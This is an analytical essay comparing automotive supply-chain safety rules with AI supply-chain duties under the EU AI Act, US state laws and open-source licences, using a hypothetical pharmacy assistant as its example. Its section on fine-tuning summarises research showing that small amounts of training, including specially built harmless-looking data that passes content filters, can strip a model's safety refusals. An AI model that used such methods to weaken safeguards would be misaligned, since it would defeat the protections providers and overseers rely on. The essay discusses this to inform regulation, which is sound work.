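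The provider's control over a hosted model also lets it repair the model for every customer at once. By contrast, one carmaker was still waiting for OpenSynergy's Bluetooth patch after nine months. A rule requiring notice of changes should therefore exempt urgent repairs. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from unannounced changes but has to install any repair itself.

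### One model and many buyers

Foundation models and car components differ less in their number of buyers than they seem to, because some car components, such as BlackBerry's QNX, also go into a great many products. Having many buyers makes individual agreements impractical but one good independent assessment more valuable, as with SESIP. Each application builder would still have to test its own product.

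A widely used model can cause the same error in a hospital, a bank and a pharmacy on the same day. Each builder sees only its own product, so none is well placed to notice the pattern. The model's provider can notice it if builders report their errors, which is a good reason to give the provider its own monitoring duty.

### Harm to people outside the contracts

Cars also injure people who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. ISO/SAE 21434 covers them by defining harm in terms of road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for someone who experiences an AI system's action but had no part in producing it. A patient who gets the wrong medicine because of the pharmacy assistant is a recipient, and the builder can consider patients in its tests much as a carmaker considers pedestrians.

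The comparison fails when someone uses a model deliberately to cause harm. A fraudster might use one to write convincing messages to strangers, either as a direct customer of the provider or with a downloaded copy. No honest application builder stands between the model and the victim, as a carmaker stands between a part and the driver, and an interface agreement would be useless because the fraudster would be the one signing it. The provider has to test for such uses and make them harder before it releases the model, even if every application builder does its work properly.

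## How law and contracts assign duties to AI companies now

UN Regulation 155 makes the carmaker answerable to the authorities and leaves its suppliers' duties to their contracts. The EU's AI Act also puts duties directly on suppliers, with different duties for companies that make foundation models and companies that build products on them. American states have regulated narrower groups of companies. Companies settle much of what these laws leave open by contract, although some of the laws limit what a contract can shift.

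### Roles in the AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI models and AI systems as different products. The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops a foundation model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market, paid or free. The provider of an AI system does the same with a finished application. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work.

For the hypothetical pharmacy assistant, the application builder is the system provider and the pharmacy chain is the deployer. The fine-tuner has no role of its own, but it may become the provider of a new model if it changes the original enough. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the fine-tuner's documents should then focus on the changes and rely on the original provider's documents for the rest.

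Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is defined by Annex III, which lists eight areas of use, including education and the courts. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and that an outside body must assess, such as many medical devices. The pharmacy assistant would probably belong to the second group, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions is a medical device.

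A company can also become a system provider without building anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company currently takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the pharmacy chain used an office chatbot to check prescriptions, it could become the provider of a medical AI system.

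The same article makes a product manufacturer the provider of an AI safety component if it sells the component with the product under its own name. The carmaker is almost in this position, but the Act leaves AI safety components in vehicles mainly to the rules on vehicle approval.

### What a model provider must tell its customers

Model providers have had to document their models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes two sets of documents. The authorities can request the first, which covers how the provider trained and tested the model, including the test results. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

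The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the second set:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model works with other hardware and software, and what a builder needs to integrate it
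- the data used for training, testing and validation, including where it came from and how the provider selected it.

The list in Annex XII covers the data used for testing but not the test results, which go only to the authorities. A provider can hardly explain a model's limitations without giving some results, so a builder can argue that Article 53 entitles it to more than the list. But if the builder of the pharmacy assistant asked how often the model gets doses wrong, the provider could reply that the annex doesn't mention error rates.

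Microchip's safety manual is more useful in this respect because it ties its assumptions to its failure analysis. A model provider can comply with Annex XII by listing suitable tasks and forbidden uses without connecting either to a test.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign commit to keeping their documents up to date and giving builders the relevant information. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also had them publish a contact point for requests from builders. Automotive interface agreements begin with a contact point too.

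Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from both sets of documents if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. Teichmann justifies the exemption on the grounds that a provider that releases its model freely gives up direct control over what others do with it.

That is a good reason not to make the provider monitor those uses, but a weaker reason to excuse it from describing the model's limitations, because the provider still knows how it trained and tested the model. A builder can test a downloaded model but can't reconstruct that history.

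### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act puts further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable and so widely used that their failures could affect public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

Providers of these models must notify the Commission. Under Article 55 (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model against theft and attack.

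According to *Regulating AI Agents*, every provider that follows the code of practice must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tests must also cover the model when it has tools and can act as an agent.

The Act is right to make the model provider responsible for these dangers, since most of them can arise even if no one builds an application on the model. But confusing two medicines is not one of the four dangers, so the pharmacy assistant's builder can't assume that anyone has tested the model for this error.

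The provider of a less capable model has no comparable duties after release. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank whose members include large technology companies, found that the Act also doesn't require these providers and the companies that build on their models to tell each other about serious incidents. If the assistant used one of these models and gave a dangerous answer, its builder might have to report it to an authority but not to the provider, even though the provider might be the only company able to retrain the model.

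The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a carmaker, a model provider doesn't need an authority's permission before it starts selling.

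### High-risk systems and vehicle approval

The provider of a high-risk AI system is the Act's nearest equivalent to a carmaker. It must manage the risks of the whole system, including those from a bought-in model. It must also make the system accurate and robust enough for its purpose and enable people to oversee it. The provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements before selling it, and must monitor the system after the sale.

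An independent body would check this for the pharmacy assistant under the rules for medical devices. For the uses in Annex III, the provider usually assesses its own system, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the necessary authorities.

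| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Model providers' documents and systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the Annex III areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amended Act is also much more lenient toward existing products than Regulation 155, which ended European sales of several older car models. An AI system that goes on sale before its deadline doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, and this exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

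A builder could therefore launch the pharmacy assistant in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting the new requirements, although medical device rules would still apply. It is hard to say how long this could last, because replacing the foundation model would probably count as a significant change, and providers of hosted models replace them often.

Deployers also have duties, unlike car drivers under Regulation 155. Teichmann lists the duties in Article 26. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, have people oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk. Most of these duties would rightly fall to the pharmacy chain, since only the chain knows whether its pharmacists read the answers before acting on them.

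When the Act was still a draft, CEPS (2022), another Brussels think tank, criticised its "linear view" of the supply chain, in which one company puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. CEPS described seven ways companies might share the work. The final Act partly meets the criticism by also regulating model providers, but this brings back a problem that making a single company accountable was meant to avoid. If the assistant gives a wrong answer, its builder can blame the model and the model provider can blame the builder's software.

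The two companies may also answer to different authorities. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendments, its AI Office also supervises many AI systems whose provider made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group. It doesn't supervise AI in medical devices, or most systems built on another company's model. National authorities would therefore supervise the pharmacy assistant while the Commission supervised the model inside it. A fault that arises between the model and the assistant could take longer to find than a fault in a car, where one authority assesses the whole vehicle.

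### A ban that divides the work

In one recent rule, the EU divides a duty itself instead of leaving the matter to contracts. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

A system provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such images. It also breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without making significant technical changes to the system, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for that purpose. For example, a design studio that uses an image generator for advertisements doesn't break the rule, even if the generator lacks safeguards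 its provider should have added.

The explanatory text in the amending regulation suggests safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. A company that builds an image application on someone else's model can add filters, but it can't clean the data used to train the model. The ban still applies to the provider of the system, not the provider of the model, so the builder needs to choose a model whose maker has already cleaned the data, or compensate with better filters.

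What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system. A company that runs the system on its own website can watch for misuse and act on reports, while a company that releases it as open source has fewer options. This division of the duty seems sensible because the deployer isn't punished for a weakness it can't see, and the builder has a strong reason to ask what is in the model.

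### The agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the Act requires something close to an automotive interface agreement. The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

The 2026 amendments strengthened this rule by adding AI models by name to the list of supplies and making breaches punishable by fines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials had agreed on changes of this kind before negotiating with the member states. Because Article 25 is part of the rules on high-risk systems, the agreement it requires becomes compulsory only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

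The EU's Article 25(4) goes further than vehicle regulation in one respect, because it requires both companies to make the agreement and lets the authorities fine either of them. Under Regulation 155, the authorities can penalize only the carmaker when a supplier withholds information. A small builder that could not otherwise persuade a large model provider to negotiate could at least point to the provider's legal duty to make the agreement.

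The rule does not specify which companies must sign agreements with each other. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers two possibilities. The builder could sign with every company whose work ends up in its system, or only with its direct suppliers, which would get what they need from their own suppliers.

Schnurr admits that the wording favours the first, but he recommends the second. A builder often doesn't know all the companies further up the chain. Companies commonly reach a model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, so their contract is with the cloud company, not the model's maker. An AI agent can add to the problem by calling an outside web service while it works, and the company running that service may never learn that it has contributed to a high-risk system.

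Carmakers and their suppliers use the second arrangement. Schnurr is probably right that it is the only practical one for ordinary documents, but the stalled Bluetooth patch shows that it works poorly for urgent matters. Warnings about dangerous faults shouldn't depend on every company in the chain passing them on.

Article 25(4) also leaves a legal gap, because it covers only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. For the pharmacy assistant, the builder would sign with the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner would need information from the model provider. The fine-tuner isn't the provider of the high-risk system, so the article doesn't cover its agreement with the model provider. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely doesn't address this exchange and asks the authorities for guidance. Until they give it, the fine-tuner could have to give the builder information that it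 has no right to obtain from the model provider, apart from whatever Article 53 entitles it to.

### How much a supplier has to reveal

Schnurr wants to limit what builders can ask for. A request should concern something the builder needs to meet a particular duty, and the more a component affects the system's risks, the more the builder should be able to ask. Without these limits, a supplier with many customers could receive many vague requests that delayed the useful ones. Suppliers might also stop selling to high-risk users if their duties were unclear, which would be a loss in fields such as medicine. CERRE published the paper with support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and the limits would suit companies that supply models. But the worry about repeated requests is real, and NXP has the same complaint about its customers.

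His solution sorts information by how sensitive it is:

- **Public:** what the component does and how it works in general, with the version stated.
- **Shared with the builder in confidence:** performance, test procedures, contacts and anything specific to the builder's product.
- **Shown only to an authority or a trusted outside firm:** security weaknesses, internal procedures and where the training data came from.

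The car industry has versions of all three: data sheets, documents that the carmaker reads on site, and confidential disclosure to the approval authority. Disclosure to an authority matters most for small AI builders, which can't inspect a provider's documents themselves. Schnurr notes that the AI Act gives such disclosure no separate legal basis, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier to inform the builder, not the authority. He thinks contracts could provide for an outside firm, and official guidance could specify when informing an authority is enough.

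The Act lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Good terms would help small builders, because a provider would find it harder to reject a clause the AI Office had recommended than one the builder had written.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from its requirement for a written agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Under a literal reading, a provider that publishes a small open-weight model owes no documents under Article 53 but must make a written agreement with every company that downloads the model and builds a high-risk system on it, even though the provider can't know who those companies are.

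Schnurr's proposal would avoid this by applying the duty only where the supplier has a direct contract with the builder about the high-risk system. Without such a contract, the builder would have to do the missing work itself, like a car company that uses unsupported software. Some builders of medical products would probably pay for a supported model instead.

### American state laws

California and New York regulate foundation model developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train foundation models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, also covers large developers of the most capable models. Neither law imposes duties on companies that only build applications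 on these models, or on organisations that use those applications.

Colorado regulates companies further down the AI supply chain. Its original 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. A lender that uses software to help decide on loans would be a typical case.

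Colorado's new AI law requires less of companies than the one it replaced. It drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers and deployers still have to disclose information and keep records, and each violation can cost up to $20,000. Deployers have to explain unfavourable decisions to consumers and offer a meaningful human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*.

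It is reasonable to make the deployer explain the decision, since it made the decision and deals with the consumer. But a bank can't explain a score without knowing what the software took into account, so it can meet this duty only if the developer is also required to disclose that information.

Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may not be enforceable then because the AI company xAI has challenged it in court. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, and that xAI didn't have to file that request until the state had finished its detailed rules. It was also unclear whether federal law would override Colorado's.

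These laws require little of most application builders before they release a product. The California and New York laws don't cover them, and Colorado's no longer requires them to assess the risks. An American carmaker, by contrast, has to certify its own vehicles and is responsible for the parts in them. Some AI products, such as medical devices, have their own federal rules, but an ordinary AI office assistant doesn't.

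### What a contract can shift

A company can use a contract to assign a task to another party, limit its own liability, or forbid certain uses. Open-source licences are the simplest example because the user can't negotiate them. Many open-weight models come with the Apache License 2.0, which was written for software long before such models existed. Under this licence, developers provide the work "as is", without any warranty, and users are responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. Unless the law or a written agreement provides otherwise, the developers aren't liable for any damage the work causes.

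The licence has no terms on testing, monitoring or repairs, and the developer doesn't have to warn anyone about a fault. It allows a company that redistributes the model to sell support or a warranty, as long as that company takes on the obligation alone. A fine-tuner could therefore download a free model and offer the pharmacy assistant's builder a support contract, but it would be promising to repair something it hadn't made and might not fully understand.

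Contracts can't remove a duty that the law gives to a particular company. A builder can pay someone to test a high-risk system, but the authorities will still hold the builder responsible for the system, as they do with carmakers. Schnurr similarly reads Article 25(4) as requiring companies to cooperate while letting them decide how. Colorado's narrower rule stops developers and deployers from using a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

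Usage policies are harder to judge, since a company can forbid a use to prevent harm or merely to avoid responsibility for it. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

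The guidelines would stop a company from advertising a chatbot to hospitals while forbidding medical use in the small print. But a provider that consistently excludes medical use could avoid the high-risk duties. If the pharmacy chain then used the chatbot to check prescriptions anyway, the chain could become the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(2) would normally require the original provider to supply technical documents, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

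That result is fair to a provider that meant what it wrote, but it is dangerous for patients because the chain would have all of the duties and almost none of the information. The law protects patients here only if the chain reads the terms and doesn't use the chatbot this way.

### The missing entries

An automotive interface agreement covers seven things. The documents that the AI Act already requires from model providers cover few of them, and an open-source licence covers none.

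| Entry in an interface agreement | Model provider's documents (Annex XII) | Written agreement for high-risk systems (Article 25(4)) | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Not listed | Not specified | None |
| Who does each task | Not listed | Only the supplier's help to the builder | None |
| Tasks left out, with reasons | Not listed | Not specified | None |
| Documents to share, such as test reports | Model description and data, but not test results | Whatever the builder needs to comply | None |
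| News of flaws and changes | Documents kept up to date, but no advance notice | Only if the builder needs it to comply | None |
| Dates for each task | Not listed | Not specified | None |
| End of support | Not listed | Not specified | None |

A finished model, like a finished chip, doesn't need a development schedule, so that gap matters less. The pharmacy assistant's builder would suffer most from the lack of advance notice of changes, warnings about faults and a date for the end of support.

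Keeping documents up to date is a poor substitute for advance notice, because a provider could replace the model and publish a correct description the same day, leaving builders no time to repeat their tests.

The written agreement could fill most of these gaps, because a builder can't monitor a high-risk system properly if its main component changes without warning. But the builder would have to make that argument to each supplier. The rule also doesn't help builders of products that aren't high-risk, which may include an office assistant that gives bad advice to thousands of employees.

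The Commission could deal with much of this by amending Annex XII to require providers to state how much notice they give before changing a model, how they warn builders about serious faults, and how long they will support each version. The Act allows the Commission to amend the annex as technology develops. Every builder would get the same information without negotiating, although providers exempt from Article 53 wouldn't have to supply it.

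### Duties that fit the company

BSA, the software trade association, wants laws to match each company's duties to its role, so that a company has to do only what its information and position in the supply chain allow. BSA argues that this also protects consumers better, because the company best placed to notice a risk must act. It points to privacy law, which separates the company that decides why and how to use personal data from the company that processes the data on the first company's instructions.

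The basic idea is sound, because a model provider can't check how every pharmacy uses its model, and a law requiring it to would produce paperwork instead of safety. But the privacy comparison is less helpful than it looks. In privacy law the supplier follows the customer's instructions, whereas a small application builder can't instruct the provider of its foundation model.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes how American software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, who had less practical control over the product. The AI Act partly corrects this imbalance by giving each company its own duties, but model providers still have more expertise and money than the companies that depend on them. Some safeguards also work better in the model itself. For example, preventing a model from repeating sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every builder to filter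 it out.

Both sides accept that companies know different things and should have different duties, but they disagree about what a company's role includes. If the role includes only what the company already knows and does, a model provider has no reason to learn about medical errors, and the duty to find them falls to the builder by default. If the role also includes what the company could easily do for other companies, the provider should at least tell builders when the model changes and collect their reports of serious errors.

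The second reading is better, mainly because it requires less work. One notice from the provider can reach every direct customer at once. Without that notice, thousands of builders would each have to test a hosted model repeatedly to find out whether it had changed.

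## When changing a model makes the changer responsible

When a company modifies another company's car or foundation model, some of the original maker's test results may no longer hold. Most modifications are harmless, so requiring every modifier to repeat all of the original maker's work would be unreasonable. But if duties never moved to the modifier, nobody would have to check the dangerous changes. The law therefore needs a threshold for when duties move. Vehicle law bases it on what the change affects, while the EU's rules for foundation models base it mainly on how much computing power the change took.

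### Changes to an approved car

UN Regulation 155 treats cars as the same vehicle type only if they share the essential features of their electronic architecture and external interfaces that matter for cybersecurity (paragraph 2.1). Adding a cellular connection might therefore create a new type, unlike changing the seat fabric.

A carmaker that modifies an approved vehicle type must notify the authority if the change affects the car's cybersecurity or the documents behind the approval (paragraph 8.1). The authority can then decide that the existing approval still covers the car, or assess the car again and require a further test report. UNECE sets no minimum size for a change, so a single altered line of code could require notification if it switched off a security check. One weakness is that the carmaker decides whether a change is relevant enough to report.

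### Vehicles built on another company's vehicle

An ambulance builder buys a finished van and adds sirens, radios and medical equipment. The carmaker holds the van's approval under Regulation 155 but never assessed the radios. UNECE's experts call the modified van a "transformed vehicle" and spent much of 2026 writing rules for such vehicles.

A proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs would require a new approval for a transformation unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original approval is still valid. The company that changes the vehicle therefore has the burden of proof. It has to describe what the added equipment does, how it connects to the original vehicle, and which components and functions are new. If it thinks the equipment's own risk is negligible, it has to explain why. A draft from May 2026 also listed software changes among the evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

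In the April draft, changes relevant to cybersecurity included adding electronic systems, connecting equipment to an unsuitable interface and altering the wiring's protection. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the approval authority would decide whether a transformation was relevant by considering its effects on the vehicle's architecture and on the security management system, as well as the risks from new connections.

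A companion amendment exempts some equipment. A device with negligible cybersecurity risk wouldn't invalidate the original approval if the company installed it to the manufacturer's specifications and introduced no new risk. Ordinary non-automotive equipment that connected to the vehicle only for power would also be exempt if it didn't increase the risk. In the ambulance, this could cover a medicine fridge that runs off the battery, but probably not a radio that exchanges data with the van's internal network. The approval application would still have to list the exempt equipment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

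According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May version of the amendment exempted low-risk devices only if they connected exclusively through an approved interface. Under a condition like this, carmakers can help simply by providing a connection meant for other companies' equipment and stating what may use it.

None of this applies yet. UNECE's working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted both texts in September 2026 and sent them on for a decision in March 2027. The exemptions would become part of the regulation itself, and the rest would go into the interpretation document that guides the authorities.

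Vehicle industry trade associations also asked for confirmation that the second manufacturer need not use the original manufacturer's approval authority, and the version the working party approved lets it use a different one. This is convenient for a small ambulance builder, but the builder's authority may never have dealt with the van. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring authorities to upload each approval and its supporting documents to a shared database.

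Companies that convert existing cars to electric or hydrogen power argue that they should be responsible only for the parts they add or modify, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EV/HFCV retrofit systems* (2026). They also point out that they have no access to carmakers' data.

It would be unfair to blame a company that converts a car for a flaw that was already in the radio. But the new motor controller might give an attacker a path to the old brakes. The carmaker couldn't have assessed that path because it didn't exist when it built the car. Only the converter could assess it, and it lacks the carmaker's data. Making the modifier responsible therefore works only if the original maker has to explain the parts that the modifier connects to.

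### Changes to a high-risk AI system

The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems is similar to the vehicle rule. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a system takes over the provider's duties. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, quotes the definition: a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

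The size of the change doesn't matter here either. Replacing the operating system may make the changer responsible, and so may using the same software for a new purpose.

A provider can avoid a new assessment by assessing planned changes ahead of time. If the hypothetical pharmacy assistant's builder had assessed its procedure for adding new medicines every week, the weekly additions wouldn't be substantial modifications. The Act applies the same principle to systems that keep learning in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this approach will help much with fine-tuning, because they know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they don't expect one soon.

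The definition also doesn't fit foundation models well, because they have no single intended purpose. It covers only changes to a system after it goes on sale, so it wouldn't apply to the pharmacy assistant's fine-tuner, which alters the model before the assistant exists.

### One third of the original training

Modifying a foundation model can create a new one under the Act, but the Act doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the number of computing operations) used to train the original model (European Commission, 2025).

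Reaching the threshold takes a very large amount of fine-tuning. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters almost unchanged, so a company reaches the threshold only if it uses about a third as much data as the original provider did.

If the provider trained the pharmacy assistant's model on 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the threshold would be about 3 trillion tokens. A fine-tuner with 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, or about one 300,000th of the threshold.

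The Commission argues that a modification above the threshold probably changes the model significantly and uses a lot of new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission expects the modified one to pose a significantly different risk, which the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model.

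Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original provider used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. For a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, this lowers the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a factor of 30. A provider that keeps its compute figure secret could therefore increase the legal burden on its customers.

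A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary model has to document the modification, but its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the extra duties for such models.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

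It is also sometimes unclear who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the customer supplies the examples, but the provider usually runs the training and keeps the resulting parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually and treats control of the parameters as an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the change is part of its own model's life cycle, and the provider must keep the model's documents up to date.

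### What a little training can do to safety

Research suggests that small amounts of training can greatly affect a model's safety, so the threshold may be a poor guide to risk.

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) reviews research on how well this training survives modification. Researchers have undone it at fairly low cost while largely preserving the model's abilities. In one study it cites, training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards, both in open models and in models that customers fine-tuned through an API.

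*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems made both substantially less safe, though training on harmful material reduced safety more. The paper also presents a training method that preserved much more of the models' safety while keeping their mathematics scores competitive, so a fine-tuner may be able to avoid much of the damage.

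*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on ordinary harmless data weakened their refusals only modestly. But training on a specially built set of harmless questions and answers weakened them sharply, even though the researchers had discarded anything an automatic filter classified as harmful. A provider that screened its customers' training data only for harmful content could miss such a set.

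A comparison by Wang and colleagues is relevant to the compute threshold. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps on each of two versions of a harmless data set, which contained the same added words in different arrangements. They then sent it 520 harmful requests. The model failed to refuse 5% of them after training on one version and 69% after training on the other. The amount of training was essentially the same, so compute can't explain the difference.

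More training didn't always do more damage. In one experiment, the smallest model's refusals weakened early in training and had largely recovered by the end.

These results have limits. The models are much smaller than the ones leading providers sell. Wang and colleagues ran each condition in the comparison only once, and they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a failure, even if it would not have helped a criminal. They deliberately built their most damaging data, which an ordinary company is unlikely to produce by chance. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm, though they note that harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

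Compute is also an unreliable guide to how capable a modified model is. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, including fine-tuning and giving a model tools. Most of them raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can work out before changing a model whether it will cross the line, and an authority can check the figure without running any tests. A company that retrains a model with a third of the original compute has probably made something the original provider can no longer answer for. The threshold is a sensible way to catch very large changes, but a company below it can't assume that the original safeguards still work.

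### Measuring the change itself

An alternative is to compare the model's behaviour before and after the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two ways to do this.

Their preferred method is to score both versions on several broad capabilities and add up the differences:

d = |C<sub>1</sub> − C′<sub>1</sub>| + |C<sub>2</sub> − C′<sub>2</sub>| + …

C<sub>1</sub> and C′<sub>1</sub> are the original and modified models' scores on the first capability. If a model's scores changed from 70, 60, 80 and 50 to 72, 60, 79 and 50, the distance would be 3. The modified version would count as a new model if the distance exceeded a limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set.

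Comparing the original and modified models' scores on four capabilities is a reasonable way to tell whether a company has made a different general-purpose model, but a poor way to detect lost safeguards. A model that no longer refuses anything could score the same as the original on all four, so the measured distance between them would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's inclinations, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding inclinations to the comparison but leave this for future work.

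The other method compares the two models' answers question by question. It detects narrower changes, but only in the subjects the questions cover. Mathematics questions, for example, wouldn't reveal that a model had started helping fraudsters.

The questions used to decide who is responsible should therefore cover the safeguards the original provider relied on. A modifier would take on duties if its change weakened one of those safeguards, made the model more capable in a dangerous field, connected it to something new or gave the product a new purpose. The modifier could avoid most of the work by showing that the provider's results still held, as an ambulance builder would under the UNECE proposal. Such a test takes more work than calculating compute, and the modifier doesn't know the result until after training.

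The two approaches can be combined. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is only one part.

### Who should control the risk from fine-tuning

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with modified models. They define modification broadly, so their "downstream developers" include companies that add tools to a model as well as those that fine-tune it.

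A government could directly regulate the companies that modify models. An authority could then act against the company that made a dangerous change without waiting for the original provider, and honest companies would know what to check. The main drawback is the number of companies involved. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Compliance would cost small firms the most relative to their size, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. Many also know too little about the original model to notice when they have damaged its safeguards.

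Alternatively, a government could make the original providers control the risk. Providers could limit how much customers fine-tune the model, check who the customers are, monitor how they use the model and test in advance how it behaves after likely modifications. The preprint of *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) also suggests that the government could require providers to refuse access to a company that has broken the rules on modification.

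Many providers already take some of these measures, and there are far fewer providers than customers to supervise. But a provider that is liable for its customers' changes may forbid them, which would increase its power over companies that need a specialised model. Monitoring customers' work also threatens their privacy. If only the original provider had duties, it could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself. Most importantly, many of these measures don't work for open-weight models.

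The cheapest option is to add no new rules and rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. Liability law can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, and it affects only companies whose products cause harm. But courts develop it slowly, and a victim may be unable to prove which company's change caused the harm. Voluntary guidance has a different weakness, which is that the companies that need it most may have little time to read it.

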